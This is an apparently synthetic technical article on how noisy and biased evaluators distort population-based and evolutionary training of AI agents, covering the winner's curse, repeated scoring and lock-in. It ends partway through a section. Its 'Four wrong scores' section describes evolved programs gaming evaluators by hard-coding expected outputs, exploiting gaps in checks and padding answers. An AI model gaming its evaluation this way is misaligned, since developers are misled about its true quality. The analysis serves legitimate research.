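# Errors in evaluation and how they distort population-based and evolutionary training of AI agents

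## Training by selection and the ways a score can be wrong

Population-based and evolutionary training improve AI systems by repeated selection. A developer runs many agents, or many versions of one agent, at once and gives each a score. The training system copies the high scorers with small changes, drops the low scorers or leaves them uncopied, and starts the next round. An agent here can be a neural network that plays a game, a computer program that searches for a mathematical object, or a language model together with the instructions and code around it. The approach comes from evolutionary computing, a field that bred programs this way long before large language models existed and that calls the score "fitness".

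The evaluator is whatever produces the score, such as a test suite, a game result, or another model acting as judge. The developer cares about the agent's true quality, meaning how well it does its intended job. No one can measure true quality directly, so the score stands in for it. A wrong score misinforms whoever reads it, and in training by selection it also determines which agents have descendants. Some kinds of error then persist from round to round while others fade, depending on the details of the training loop.

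### Population-based training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, gave the method its name and its usual form. They worked at DeepMind, and their problem was the choice of hyperparameters: settings that govern how a network learns but that learning itself does not adjust, such as the learning rate, which fixes how large a step each update takes. One could train many networks side by side with different settings and keep the best, which spends most of the computing on poor settings. Or one could train them one after another and learn from each result, which takes very long. Population-based training runs the networks side by side but moves weights and settings between them on the way:

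1. Every member of the population trains in parallel, with its own hyperparameters, by gradient descent. This is a long series of small changes to the network's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned), each in the direction that improves a training objective.
2. At intervals the system scores every member. In the experiments with reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards that a game or simulated world pays out, the score was the mean reward over the last ten episodes.
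3. A member that has trained long enough since its last comparison comes up for a new one. For the game-playing agents that meant one to ten million steps of play.
4. If the comparison goes badly, the system overwrites the member's weights and hyperparameters with those of a better one. Under truncation selection, a member in the bottom 20 percent copies a member drawn at random from the top 20 percent. A more cautious rule pits the member against one random rival and copies the rival only if its ten-episode mean is higher and a statistical test (Welch's t-test) finds the gap larger than chance would readily produce.
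5. The system then changes the copied hyperparameters at random, typically multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, scores the member afresh, and lets training go on from the copied weights.

Jaderberg and colleagues call the copying step "exploit". People who study evaluation errors use that word for behaviour that raises a score through a flaw in the evaluator without raising true quality, so "copying" is less likely to confuse readers. A lineage is an agent together with its ancestors or descendants by copying. When training ends, the developer keeps the member of the population with the highest score.

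On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D tasks, a population of 40 networks trained this way reached 106 percent of human performance, against 93 percent for 40 networks with random settings and no copying. On four Atari games, the figure rose from 147 to 181 percent. Jaderberg and colleagues also tested which parts of the method produced the gain. In a toy problem with two members, most of it came from copying, and the random changes added little. On DeepMind Lab, the best results required both copied weights and adapted hyperparameters. Copying relies on the score, so errors in the score affect a step that produces much of the method's gain.

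*A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) later turned the scheme into a service. A central controller assigns short stretches of training, and the result of each stretch is compared with one random opponent, usually from the last two generations. The next stretch starts from the winner's saved weights. Developers have since applied the idea to post-training language models.

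### The same loop on programs

Evolutionary program search evolves a population of computer programs instead of training a network, and a large language model writes the changes. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). It draws a parent program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration, and builds a prompt from them. The language model replies with an edit. The system applies the edit to the parent, runs the evaluator on the resulting child, and stores the child with its score. After thousands of rounds, AlphaEvolve had found, among other things, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method since 1969 had needed.

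The user supplies the evaluator. If the problem is to find large graphs with some property, the evaluator runs the evolved program to get a graph, checks that it has the property, and returns its size. The evolved program is often itself a search procedure. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) gave each program a fixed time budget, such as 100 seconds, and scored it by the quality of the best object it found in that time. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* likewise requires customers to provide working code and specify the metrics that the search will optimise.

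AlphaEvolve is closed-source, but open systems follow its design and publish their rules. In *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), a program's chance of becoming a parent in the refinement step is proportional to one divided by its rank. With ten programs, the best is picked about 34 percent of the time and the worst about 3 percent. A program that crashes scores zero. OpenEvolve, an open imitation of AlphaEvolve, also makes higher-scoring programs more likely to become parents (*Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code*, 2026). These systems therefore drop low scorers by making them unlikely parents, and a poor program can stay in the database for the whole run while seldom or never having a child.

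Many of these systems also divide the population into islands, which are sub-populations that evolve separately and exchange agents only at intervals. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) write in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* that, without islands, parent choice can settle too early around one high-scoring solution and leave other promising directions unexplored. Their runs used five islands with a migration every 50 iterations. CodeEvolve copies top programs to neighbouring islands, but a program may leave its home island only once, and the island's best program never leaves, which preserves its uniqueness. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), a persistent language-model agent runs each island, sees strong programs from neighbouring islands in a summary, and chooses whether to use them.

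A second way to counter early convergence is to use an archive called MAP-Elites. The user chooses some features of a program, such as its length or running time, and the system divides the space of features into cells. It keeps the best-scoring program in each cell, so a short, slow program competes only with other short, slow programs.

### Agents that change while the model stays fixed

Much of the recent work applies the loop to agents built on a language model, keeping the model's weights fixed and evolving the text or code around it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the agent is a program that writes software with the help of a fixed model, and between tests it is asked to improve its own code. Each child that can still edit code joins an archive. An archived agent's chance of becoming a parent rises roughly in proportion to its score, falls with the number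 of children it already has, and never reaches zero. Over 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, rose from 20 to 50 percent. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents could also edit the procedure that proposes the improvements, though in the main experiments they could not change the evaluation or the choice of parents.

A simpler variant evolves a "skill", a page of written instructions that the model reads before it starts work. *SkillOpt* (2026) splits the available tasks into three parts. The first supplies experience for writing candidate skills. The second, the selection set, is used to decide which candidate to keep. The third is used only for the final report and gives a held-out score, meaning a score on tasks that played no role in selection or feedback. The population may be as small as two, the current skill and a proposed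 replacement, and selection then becomes an acceptance rule that determines when a new version replaces the old one. In *MedSkill-E²* (2026), a system for medical agents, a revision replaces the original only if it scores strictly higher on the same tasks. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compared several methods of this type and found one without such a rule, which saves any new document that is not empty and differs from the last. A method without selection cannot make selection errors, but it also has no way to remove bad changes.

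### What can serve as an evaluator

Evaluators differ in how much their scores wobble and in what they get wrong consistently.

| Evaluator | Example | Where random error comes from | Where lasting error comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program | AlphaEvolve's scoring of a mathematical construction | Nowhere, if the check is exact; random seeds, if the evolved program searches at random | Gaps in the check, such as a condition tested only at sample points |
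| Test suite | Software tasks for the Darwin Gödel Machine | The language model's random choice of words | Loose tests, or an unrepresentative choice of tasks |
| Game result or episode reward | Mean of ten episodes in population-based training | Starting positions, opponents, the agent's own random moves | A reward that pays for something beside the real goal |
| Comparison with reference answers | BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with human ones | Little, for a fixed set of sentences | Good translations in unexpected words |
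| Learned scorer | A reward model, trained to predict human ratings | Little, for a fixed output | Features that the model learned to overrate |
| Language model as judge | AlphaEvolve's optional grading of a program's simplicity | The judge's random choice of words | A preference for length, confidence or a certain style |

Developers often combine several tests or scores. AlphaEvolve can run a cascade, in which a program must do well on small, easy tests before it is run on more demanding ones, and its evaluator can return several scores at once. Li and colleagues likewise treated fitness as a list of measures, partly because individual measures are sometimes missing in noisy data.

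### Choosing whom to copy, and rewarding behaviour

A score has two separate uses in these systems. It can decide which agents the system copies, and it can serve as the reward or objective that shapes an agent's behaviour during training. Jaderberg and colleagues use different notation for the two functions. Gradient descent improves a training objective, while selection uses the metric the developer actually cares about. The two need not be the same, although they "ought to be correlated".

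"Population Based Training of Neural Networks" most clearly separates the measure used for training from the one used for selection in its translation experiment. Each of 32 networks learned from example translations by gradient descent, which needs an objective that responds smoothly to small changes in the weights. BLEU doesn't respond smoothly, so it was used only to select among the networks, every 2,000 steps. The image generation experiment used three measures: one to train the networks, a score from a small image classifier to select among them, and a score from a different classifier for the final report. Selecting on the reported measure might have overfitted the models to it, according to the paper.

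The game-playing agents had no such separation, because the same rewards both trained and ranked them. Suppose a game gives points for a useless action. Training pushes every member of the population towards that action, even if none has found a clever way to do it, and selection then favours the members that moved furthest towards it. Selection therefore reinforces the drift, whereas a metric that ignored the action would work against it.

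When the language model's weights are fixed, scores don't train it. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve as working entirely at inference time, meaning that it uses a finished model without further training. The search then exploits a flaw in the evaluator only after an edit happens to hit on it. This may happen soon, though, because AlphaEvolve includes the scores of earlier programs in the prompt, so the model can write more programs like those that scored well. Some systems also use the results to train the model that writes the programs. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), for example, builds on the AlphaEvolve pipeline, but Assumpção and colleagues class it as a reinforcement learning framework.

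### The four parts of a score

For any agent and any one act of scoring, write

**score = true quality + common offset + inherited error + evaluation noise**

The common offset is the same amount added to or subtracted from every agent's score by the evaluator. Inherited error arises when the evaluator rates one of an agent's habits too high or too low. The error recurs whenever the agent or its copies are scored, because they all keep the habit. Evaluation noise is the random error that remains, and it differs each time the same agent is scored.

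Selection compares agents. Subtract agent B's score from agent A's and the offset disappears:

score(A) − score(B) = difference in true quality + difference in inherited error + difference in noise

*EvoGuard* (2026), for example, trains a selector to pick the better of two skills without estimating how good either one is, on the grounds that replacement needs only their relative order. On pairs of skills that were not in its training data, the selector picked the better one 95 percent of the time.

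Averaging n independent scorings reduces the standard deviation (the typical size of the random error) by a factor of √n. MedSkill-E² runs every task three times for this reason, which cuts the noise from re-running a task by a factor of about 1.7. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests some agents on more tasks than others. On SWE-bench, each new agent starts with 10 tasks, those that can still edit code go on to a total of 60, and only the top two in the archive, if they also pass 40 percent, are tested on 200. If each task had an independent 40 percent chance of success, the score's standard deviation would be about 15 percentage points on 10 tasks, 6 on 60 and 3.5 on 200.

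Those figures overstate the noise in the strict sense, because part of the spread comes from which tasks happen to be in the set. An agent solves some tasks every time and never solves others, so this part stays the same when the agent is tested again on the same tasks. It behaves as inherited error, which more repetitions will not remove but a new set of tasks will reveal.

Repeated scoring can do harm when inherited error is large. Suppose two agents have true qualities of 50 and 47 points, and the evaluator's scores have bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 5. If the evaluator scores each agent once, the worse one comes out ahead about one time in three. With 25 scorings of each, that happens less than 2 percent of the time. If the worse agent also has an inherited error of 5 points in its favour, it comes out ahead 61 percent of the time with one scoring of each and 92 percent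 of the time with 25. Only an evaluator with different flaws can reveal the error.

How long a random error in a score lasts depends on whether the score is measured again. Population-based training keeps scoring its members, so a more ordinary score soon replaces a lucky one. A program database, in its simplest form, scores each program once and keeps the result. *DIVE* (2026), which evolves several populations of skills for a fixed model, stores each skill's response to every validation question once and uses the stored responses when it assembles the final set. This saves computation and keeps the comparisons consistent with each other. But a lucky response then counts in every comparison that involves the skill, even though a copy of the skill would not inherit the luck.

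The formula is a simplification. Real scores have floors and ceilings, noise can be larger for some agents than for others, and a random change may remove an inherited error as easily as it passes one on. The formula also treats true quality as a single number, which is too simple for most jobs. It is still good enough for sorting errors by their effect on selection, as four cases show.

### Four wrong scores

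If a grader marks every agent two points too low, the scores share a common offset. This doesn't affect rules that use only the order of the scores, such as truncation selection, CodeEvolve's selection by rank and a strict comparison of two skills. It does affect rules that use the size of the score. With the Darwin Gödel Machine's 40 percent threshold, for example, a strict enough grader would keep good agents from ever reaching the larger test. When agents are selected in proportion to score, two agents with 4 and 8 points have odds of one to two, but the deduction leaves them with 2 and 6 points and odds of one to three. Order is also preserved only if every score has the same offset. If the strict grader replaces a lenient one halfway through a run, every old score in the database has a two-point advantage over every new one. MedSkill-E² avoids this by scoring the original and its revisions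 on the same tasks with the same model and the same limits. Where the score is also the reward, even a uniform deduction can change behaviour, because an agent that loses two points at every step of a game does better to end the game early.

A second agent owes its high score to a lucky random seed, the number that starts a computer's sequence of random choices. If the seed helped during scoring, by giving the agent easy starting positions in the ten episodes that counted, the error is noise. The agent's copies will not repeat the lucky result, and a second scoring will mostly remove the error. The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the agent's quality, an effect known as the winner's curse. If the seed helped during training instead, the score may be accurate. Jaderberg and colleagues observed that agents "lucky in environment exploration" spread quickly to other members of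 the population, and they counted this as a strength of the method. Such an agent had found something useful in the game and stored what it learned in its weights, so its copies were better too. However, the copying step also spreads the agent's hyperparameters as if they had contributed to the discovery, when they may have had no part in it.

Some language-model judges give higher marks to longer answers, and averaging repeated scores doesn't remove this bias. An agent that pads its answers passes the habit to its descendants, so the error is inherited. It might be caught by a human reader, a judge given answers cut to equal length, or a set of questions with checkable answers. While all agents write at about the same length, the bias adds about the same amount to each score and cancels like any offset. Once a change makes one agent wordier than the rest, selection starts to push the population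 towards longer answers. A developer who tests the judge only on the first generation could find the ranking sound and miss the error.

The last case is a program that has the expected outputs written into its code instead of computing them. It may score perfectly on the selection set, but its true quality is close to zero, so almost the whole score is inherited error. Re-running the evaluation may not reveal the problem, because a fully deterministic evaluator returns the same score each time. Testing the program on new inputs does. Ishibashi and colleagues list hard-coded outputs among the ways evolved programs can cheat, and they warn that one such program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and fill the population with similar programs. Georgiev and colleagues found a subtler version in their mathematical searches, where the evaluator tested conditions such as positivity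 only at separate points and programs found solutions that exploited the gaps. Padding and hard-coding both count as exploits when they raise the score without raising true quality, but a padded answer may still be decent, while a hard-coded program does no useful work.

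## Why the winner of a noisy comparison is overrated

A system that keeps the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky agents, so the winner's score tends to overstate its true performance, even if the evaluator is right on average about every candidate. The size of this effect, called the winner's curse, depends on how much the candidates really differ, how noisy the evaluator is, and how many candidates compete.

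### The size of the overstatement

Suppose a system scores K candidates once each. Their true qualities have standard deviation s, and the evaluator adds independent noise with standard deviation e. Both the qualities and the noise are normally distributed, and for now the evaluator makes no inherited errors.

1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²).
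2. The highest of K draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 lies, on average, some distance k(K) above the mean. This distance is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The winner's measured lead over the average candidate is therefore k(K) × √(s² + e²).
3. True quality accounts for the fraction s²/(s² + e²) of the variance in the scores. Because the noise has nothing to do with quality, the same fraction of any measured lead is real on average. Candidates that score 10 points above the mean are, as a group, only 10 × s²/(s² + e²) points better than the mean.

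Together these steps give

**real lead = k(K) × s² / √(s² + e²)**

If 20 candidates have true qualities with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the evaluator's noise has a standard deviation of 4 points, the top scorer will on average score about 8.4 points above the mean. Only a fifth of that lead is real, so the winner is about 1.7 points better than the average candidate. If the system instead scores every candidate 16 times and averages the results, the noise falls from 4 points to 1. The winner's measured lead then shrinks to about 4.2 points, but its real lead grows to about 3.3.

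Comparing more candidates produces a better winner but also inflates its score more. With 100 candidates, each scored once, the winner's real lead in this example rises from 1.7 to 2.2 points, while the overstatement in its score rises from 6.7 to 9.0 points.

A candidate that beats the average candidate may also still be worse than its parent, because most random changes to a working agent make it worse. If the average candidate is 3 points worse than its parent, the winner among 20 candidates scored once each will seem about 5.4 points better than the parent but actually be about 1.3 points worse. This assumes that the parent's quality is known exactly, which it seldom is.

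Repeated scoring reduces noise but not inherited error. Suppose the evaluator also misjudges the candidates' habits, and these errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the spread in true quality. If each candidate is scored once, the winner has a real lead of about 1.5 points and an equal amount of inherited error in its favour. Scoring each candidate sixteen times raises both figures to 2.5 points.

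### Breeders, analysts and the discount

Animal and plant breeders have long used the same relation, which they call the breeder's equation, to predict the results of selection. It is written R = h²S, where S is the selected parents' lead over the population average, h² is the heritability (the fraction of the variation that parents pass on), and R is the offspring's lead. If a farmer breeds from sheep that weigh 10 kilograms more than the flock average and the heritability of weight is 0.3, the offspring should grow to be about 3 kilograms heavier than average. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) derive the winner's curse for agents that rewrite themselves and recover the breeder's equation as a special case, with s²/(s² + e²) in place of heritability. They credit the equation to Lush (1937) and to Falconer and Mackay (1996).

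Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, after *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). An analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. On average, that project is worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally valuable projects and estimates that have a standard deviation of 1, the average gap is 0.85, which is k(3). The older name "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the company that most overestimates the oil under a tract of seabed tends to win the right to drill there.

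Smith and Winkler proposed shrinking each estimate towards the average before using it. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a system that improves prompts through repeated experiments, applies this kind of shrinkage to its own results. In each cycle, the system promotes the candidate with the largest measured gain, and chaining those gains together gives a 29.4 percent improvement. The paper calls that figure optimistically biased and shrinks each cycle's gain, with more shrinkage for noisier measurements.

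If every candidate has the same noise, the discount corrects the winner's score but leaves the ranking unchanged. If the noise differs between candidates, the discount can also change which one is the best choice. With the 2-point spread from the example, a candidate that scores 8 points above average with a noise of 4 has an expected real lead of 1.6. A candidate that scores 4 points above average with a noise of 1 has an expected real lead of 3.2, so it is the better choice.

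Unequal noise is common among trained agents. In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024) ran control policies, which were trained neural networks, 256 times each in a simulator. When they added random disturbances to the actions of a simulated four-legged walker, the typical deviation in returns was 0.87 for policies from one training algorithm and 119 for policies from another. If each policy were scored only once, the erratic ones would be much more likely to get an extreme score.

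The best correction also depends on its purpose, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) argues for randomised experiments. Choosing the best candidate is a different problem from estimating how good the chosen one is. A training loop has to choose candidates in every round, while a developer needs the estimate to report the loop's progress.

### Tests on agents that rewrite their instructions

Hu and Tang checked the formula on Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions while their weights stayed fixed. The tasks included sorting questions by type and solving school mathematics problems. In each round a model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and Hu and Tang scored each version on 600 questions that were never used in the rewriting process. They then split these questions many times, using a small set to choose the winner and the rest to measure its real lead.

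Across nine combinations of model, task and software, the formula predicted the fraction of the winner's measured lead that was real with an average error of 0.064. The error fell to 0.034 when Hu and Tang replaced the bell curve with the actual distribution of effects. With the bell curve, the formula overestimated the real fraction when a few disastrous rewrites stretched the distribution, because much of the measured spread then came from the gap between disasters and ordinary versions rather than from differences among good versions. When the winner was chosen on 16 questions, between 1 and 51 percent of its measured lead was real. The noise in this analysis comes from the choice of questions.

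These loops also made harmful changes. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace, and the average loss was between 0.2 and 13.5 points, depending on the setting.

### Near-chance selection among agent skills

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of such noise so far. Zeng, Lan and colleagues also studied agents with fixed model weights, whose prompts, skills, memories or surrounding code evolve. They hypothesize that these agents often stop improving because the evaluator can't identify the better versions that the language model proposes. They define true quality as the average score an agent would get over many repeated evaluations, so any inherited error counts as quality in their results.

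The researchers first tested whether good proposals exist. A language model wrote 100 skills after examining attempts at ten tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line jobs. An agent then used each skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks, for 16,000 attempts in all. With up to two hours per attempt, the agent succeeded 49.2 percent of the time using a randomly drawn skill. Picking the best of the 100 skills separately for each task would give an estimated success rate of 61.8 percent.

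Most of that rise comes from the winner's curse. Zeng and colleagues simulated 100 identical skills, ran the same estimation procedure on them, and got 58.4 percent. So about 9 of the 12.5 points would appear even if no skill were better than any other, leaving about 3.4 points as evidence of real differences. That remainder depends on a statistical setting. With the tightest setting they tried, it fell to 2.2 points and was no longer clearly distinguishable from the simulation.

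The paper also cites one skill that reached a 57.5 percent success rate across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average skill. Chance alone could produce a gap this large. A success rate measured over 160 attempts can have a standard deviation of up to 4 points from chance, so the best of 100 identical skills could score as much as 10 points above the mean. The comparison with simulated identical skills is stronger evidence that some proposals help.

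The second test used a separate pool of 100 skills, and the goal was to pick out the better ones from their results on 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. Each selection method used one attempt per skill on each task, or two for the rules taken from existing systems. The remaining attempts showed which skill was actually better.

| Selection method | How often it picked the better of two skills |
|---|---|
| One pass-or-fail result | 49.7% |
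| Rule from SkillOpt-Lite, a system that evolves skills | 48.6% |
| Rule from GEPA, a system that evolves prompts | 48.6% |
| Language model grading one attempt at a time | 45.4% |
| Language model comparing two attempts | 49.0% |
| Language model listing errors and estimating success | 46.9% |

None of the methods was reliably better than a coin toss. The language-model judges read the full record of an attempt without being told whether it had succeeded, but the extra detail didn't help them. Skills that lowered performance made up 30.5 percent of the pool and 62.1 percent of the skills that the single-result rule accepted. This result is less certain, with a margin of error of 43 points either way.

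Near-chance accuracy is expected with so little information. Suppose one skill succeeds on a task 55 percent of the time and another 45 percent. After one attempt each, they often both pass or both fail, and the choice between them is random. The chance of picking the better skill is 50 percent plus half the difference in success rates, or only 55 percent here. Practical loops add up results over more tasks, so the table alone doesn't show that they select at random.

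Zeng and colleagues' third test, which looked at complete loops, is more telling. They took eight runs each of SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA with two language models and re-scored every version about eight times per task on the same 18 tasks the loops had used for selection. By the loops' own scores, the agents had improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points by the end. On re-scoring, the change ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. Since the tasks were the same, an unrepresentative choice of tasks can't explain the gap.

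A rough calculation gives a similar figure. On the benchmark's 53 test tasks, the noise of one evaluation was typically 3.5 to 4 points, which corresponds to 6 to 7 points on 18 similar tasks. SkillOpt-Lite ran for three rounds on this benchmark, so each run compared up to four versions, including the starting one. The highest-scoring of four equally good versions would appear to have gained 1.03 times the noise on average, or 6 to 7 points. Noise alone could therefore produce almost all of the progress in the loops' own scores.

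Noisy choices also drove the runs apart. All runs of a method started from the same version, but by the last round the standard deviation in true quality between runs had grown to about 2 to 5 points (a variance of 4.2 to 24.5 squared points). Zeng and colleagues describe this as an unguided random walk in which every noisy acceptance is another step. Some divergence would occur even with perfect selection, because the language model proposes different changes in each run. But the lack of gain on re-scoring shows that selection wasn't correcting the drift.

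Developers face the same problem when they compare methods. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 published comparisons, in which the new method beat its strongest rival by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results included a variance estimate. On Terminal-Bench, detecting such a margin reliably would take about 23 runs of each method. A single run of each of four methods identified the best one 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

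Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that all three tests of selection used only Terminal-Bench and that the re-scored loops covered only two methods and two models. Agents that learn by changing their weights may behave differently. The experiments also leave out systems such as AlphaEvolve, which evolve a program and score it deterministically. Zeng and colleagues note that such systems have made steady gains in several fields. Some agents in the study also showed much larger gains, though the paper traces most of the largest to flaws in the evaluators.

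### Lucky pipelines

A smaller study found signs of the same problem in an evolving population. *Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) used evolutionary search to arrange small language models into pipelines that write code, run it and try to repair the errors. The search changed which models filled which roles, their prompts and the number of repair steps, but not the model weights. Each generation had 20 pipelines, and the system scored each one once on 25 programming problems, so one lucky solution raised a pipeline's score by 4 percentage points.

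The best pipeline from the search solved 106 of 164 problems in a single full test but averaged 98.2 over five tests. McAndrews concludes that scoring each pipeline once selects "lucky genomes", where a genome is the description of a pipeline. Results from two searches are consistent with this. A pipeline that scored 22 out of 25 during its search averaged 93.8 on the full set, while one that scored 21 averaged 98.2. However, the two searches drew their 25 problems differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

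The evidence for lucky selection is weaker than the conclusion suggests. McAndrews compared single tests with five-test averages for four configurations, and all four averages were 5 to 7 percent lower. But three of the configurations were built by hand, so the search can't have selected them for lucky scores. Their single results were also 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations above their averages, which chance alone would rarely produce for all three. Perhaps McAndrews picked the single results in some other way, or the test conditions changed. The study shows that single scores can mislead, but a controlled test of lucky selection would require running the same search with single and repeated scoring and comparing the winners.

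### When noise does little harm

Noise inflates the winner's score less when the candidates differ a lot. A table in Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) shows how quickly this inflation shrinks as the gaps between candidates grow, for three options with evenly spaced true values and a noise of 1.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected overstatement | Chance of choosing the best |
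|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The correction fixed a simulation error that had made the overstatement seem to shrink faster than it does. For a gap of 1, the original paper reported an overstatement of 0.22 instead of 0.54. A selection procedure can therefore pick the better option most of the time and still overestimate how good that option is.

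Some gains in agent evolution are also too large for luck alone to explain. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points on SWE-bench over 80 rounds. If its agents had all been equally good, with a noise of 6 points in their scores, the best of 80 scores would have been about 15 points too high, which is only half of the reported gain.

In *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents*, Mishler uses data from five tasks to argue that noisy evaluators can be tolerated. The article appeared on the website of TensorZero, which makes software for building such agents. For each task, it compared 25 agents with different prompts and underlying models, using 50 attempts per agent. An automated evaluator picked the better of two agents 97 percent of the time in a simple grid world, 87 percent in the word game Wordle, and 64 percent in the two hardest cases. In Wordle, the evaluator's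 grades for single attempts had a correlation of only 0.41 with success, but its average grades for whole agents correlated at 0.96 with their success rates.

These results are compatible with those of Zeng and colleagues because Mishler's comparison was easier. Mishler's agents ran on different models, which probably made the real differences larger than those between 100 skills for one model, and the evaluator had 50 attempts to average instead of one or two. Mishler also computed the evaluator's ranking and the correct ranking from the same 50 attempts, so an agent that happened to do well on them counted as truly better. The test therefore measures how well the evaluator recognises success, but leaves out the luck in the agent's performance.

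A large population offers another kind of protection. Suppose a system copies the top 20 percent of a large population and, as before, the standard deviation is 2 for true quality (s) and 4 for noise (e). The copied agents are on average 1.25 points better than the population average. Without noise they would be 2.8 points better, so selection keeps 45 percent of its effect even though the noise is twice as large as the real differences. In general, the fraction it keeps is s/√(s² + e²).

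A larger population makes this progress more dependable. If the system copies only four agents, luck can shift their average quality by nearly a point in either direction, which is almost as much as the expected gain. With 200 copied agents, the typical shift is little more than a tenth of a point. Individual mistakes then mostly cancel within a generation, provided that no single lucky agent gets a large share of the copies. A loop that keeps only one agent gets no such averaging. Even a large population can get worse if the average change to an agent does more harm than noisy selection can offset. The developer who finally picks the single highest scorer also still faces the full winner's curse.

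### More repeats or more candidates

Every repeat scoring uses computing that could have gone to another candidate. How to divide the budget between repeats and candidates is an old question in evolutionary computing, and Hu and Tang cite Hammel and Bäck (1994), Beyer (2000), and Arnold and Beyer (2006) on noisy evolution strategies as work related to their own model. For a single round, we can answer the question with the formula for the real lead. The table below compares ways to divide 320 scorings, assuming a true spread of 2 points and a noise of 4 points per scoring.

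| Candidates | Scorings of each | Measured lead | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 1 | 13.0 | 2.6 |
| 160 | 2 | 9.3 | 3.1 |
| 80 | 4 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 8 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 16 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 32 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 64 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The best of these divisions is 40 candidates with eight scorings each, and anything from 20 to 80 candidates does nearly as well. With too many candidates, each gets too few scorings to identify the best one, and with too few candidates, there may be no outstanding one to find. A developer who chose the division with the largest measured lead would pick 320 candidates with one scoring each and get a worse agent than most of the other divisions produce.

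The best split between candidates and repeats depends on the noise. If one scoring had a noise of 1 point instead of 4, scoring all 320 candidates once would be best, for a real lead of about 5.2 points. Repeats help most when the noise is large compared with the differences between candidates, as in late rounds when most of the easy improvements are gone. The calculation leaves out the compute needed to write a candidate. If a language model has to study many failed attempts before it can propose a change, each candidate takes more compute, and the best split moves towards fewer candidates with more repeats.

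Zeng and colleagues ran the full SkillOpt-Lite loop for up to eight rounds, averaging 16 attempts per task instead of relying on one when deciding whether to keep a new skill. Over 16 runs, the average final test score rose from 61.4 to 64.4 percent, and the best agent's score from 64.8 to 72.7 percent. With one attempt per task, an ordinary skill sometimes scored around 80 percent by luck. Later skills couldn't beat that score, so evolution stalled within four rounds.

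The improvement took 16 times as many validation attempts, and the loop with single attempts didn't get the extra computing for more candidates or runs. The experiment therefore shows that less noise can help evolution, but not that repeated attempts were the best use of that computing.

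## Small test sets used again and again

In the calculations so far, the noise was new in every round. But most real loops choose between versions on the same few tasks every round, so a version that happens to suit those tasks keeps its advantage. This luck makes the current version harder to replace and appears as progress in the loop's own records.

### Lock-in

Suppose a selection set has 16 questions. The current version has a true success rate of 50 percent but happened to get 11 right. A new version with a true rate of 60 percent must get at least 12 right to replace it. If the two versions' answers are unrelated, the chance of that is 17 percent. If the current version had got 8 right, as its true rate implies, the new version's chance of replacing it would have been 72 percent.

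Hu and Tang call this effect lock-in. It can make a loop keep a version chosen partly by luck, but it also blocks harmful changes. In the example, a worse version with a true rate of 40 percent would beat a score of 8 about 14 percent of the time and a score of 11 only 0.5 percent of the time. The lucky score thus works like a strict but unintended rule for accepting changes.

Lock-in is weaker when the new version resembles the old one. A small edit to an instruction leaves most answers unchanged, so the edited version keeps most of the old version's lucky successes and starts close to the score it has to beat. How much lock-in matters therefore depends on how many lucky successes successive versions share, which is hard to estimate without an experiment.

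### Reported and real progress in a single line of versions

Hu and Tang ran the most detailed experiment so far on reusing a small test set. As in their runs described earlier, a Qwen model with fixed weights writes four new versions of its own instruction per round. Each main loop keeps one current instruction and shows the model four questions it got wrong with that instruction. The best new version replaces the current one if it scores higher on the selection set. The loop runs for 20 rounds on the same selection set and never uses the 600 held-out questions in its decisions.

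Hu and Tang's first runs were flawed because the four failures came from the selection set, so a larger set gave the model more varied examples to learn from as well as a more accurate score. For the main study, they took the failures from a separate pool of 256 questions. They also drew 600 new held-out questions, ran each arrangement eight times, and wrote down the design and five hypotheses before the first run. They finished the analysis script ten minutes after the launch, when 16 of the 336 runs were complete.

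The study tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights on three tasks: TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table shows results for loops that kept any rewrite with a higher score. Inflation is the final selection-set score minus the held-out score, and the real gain is the improvement on the held-out questions, both in percentage points.

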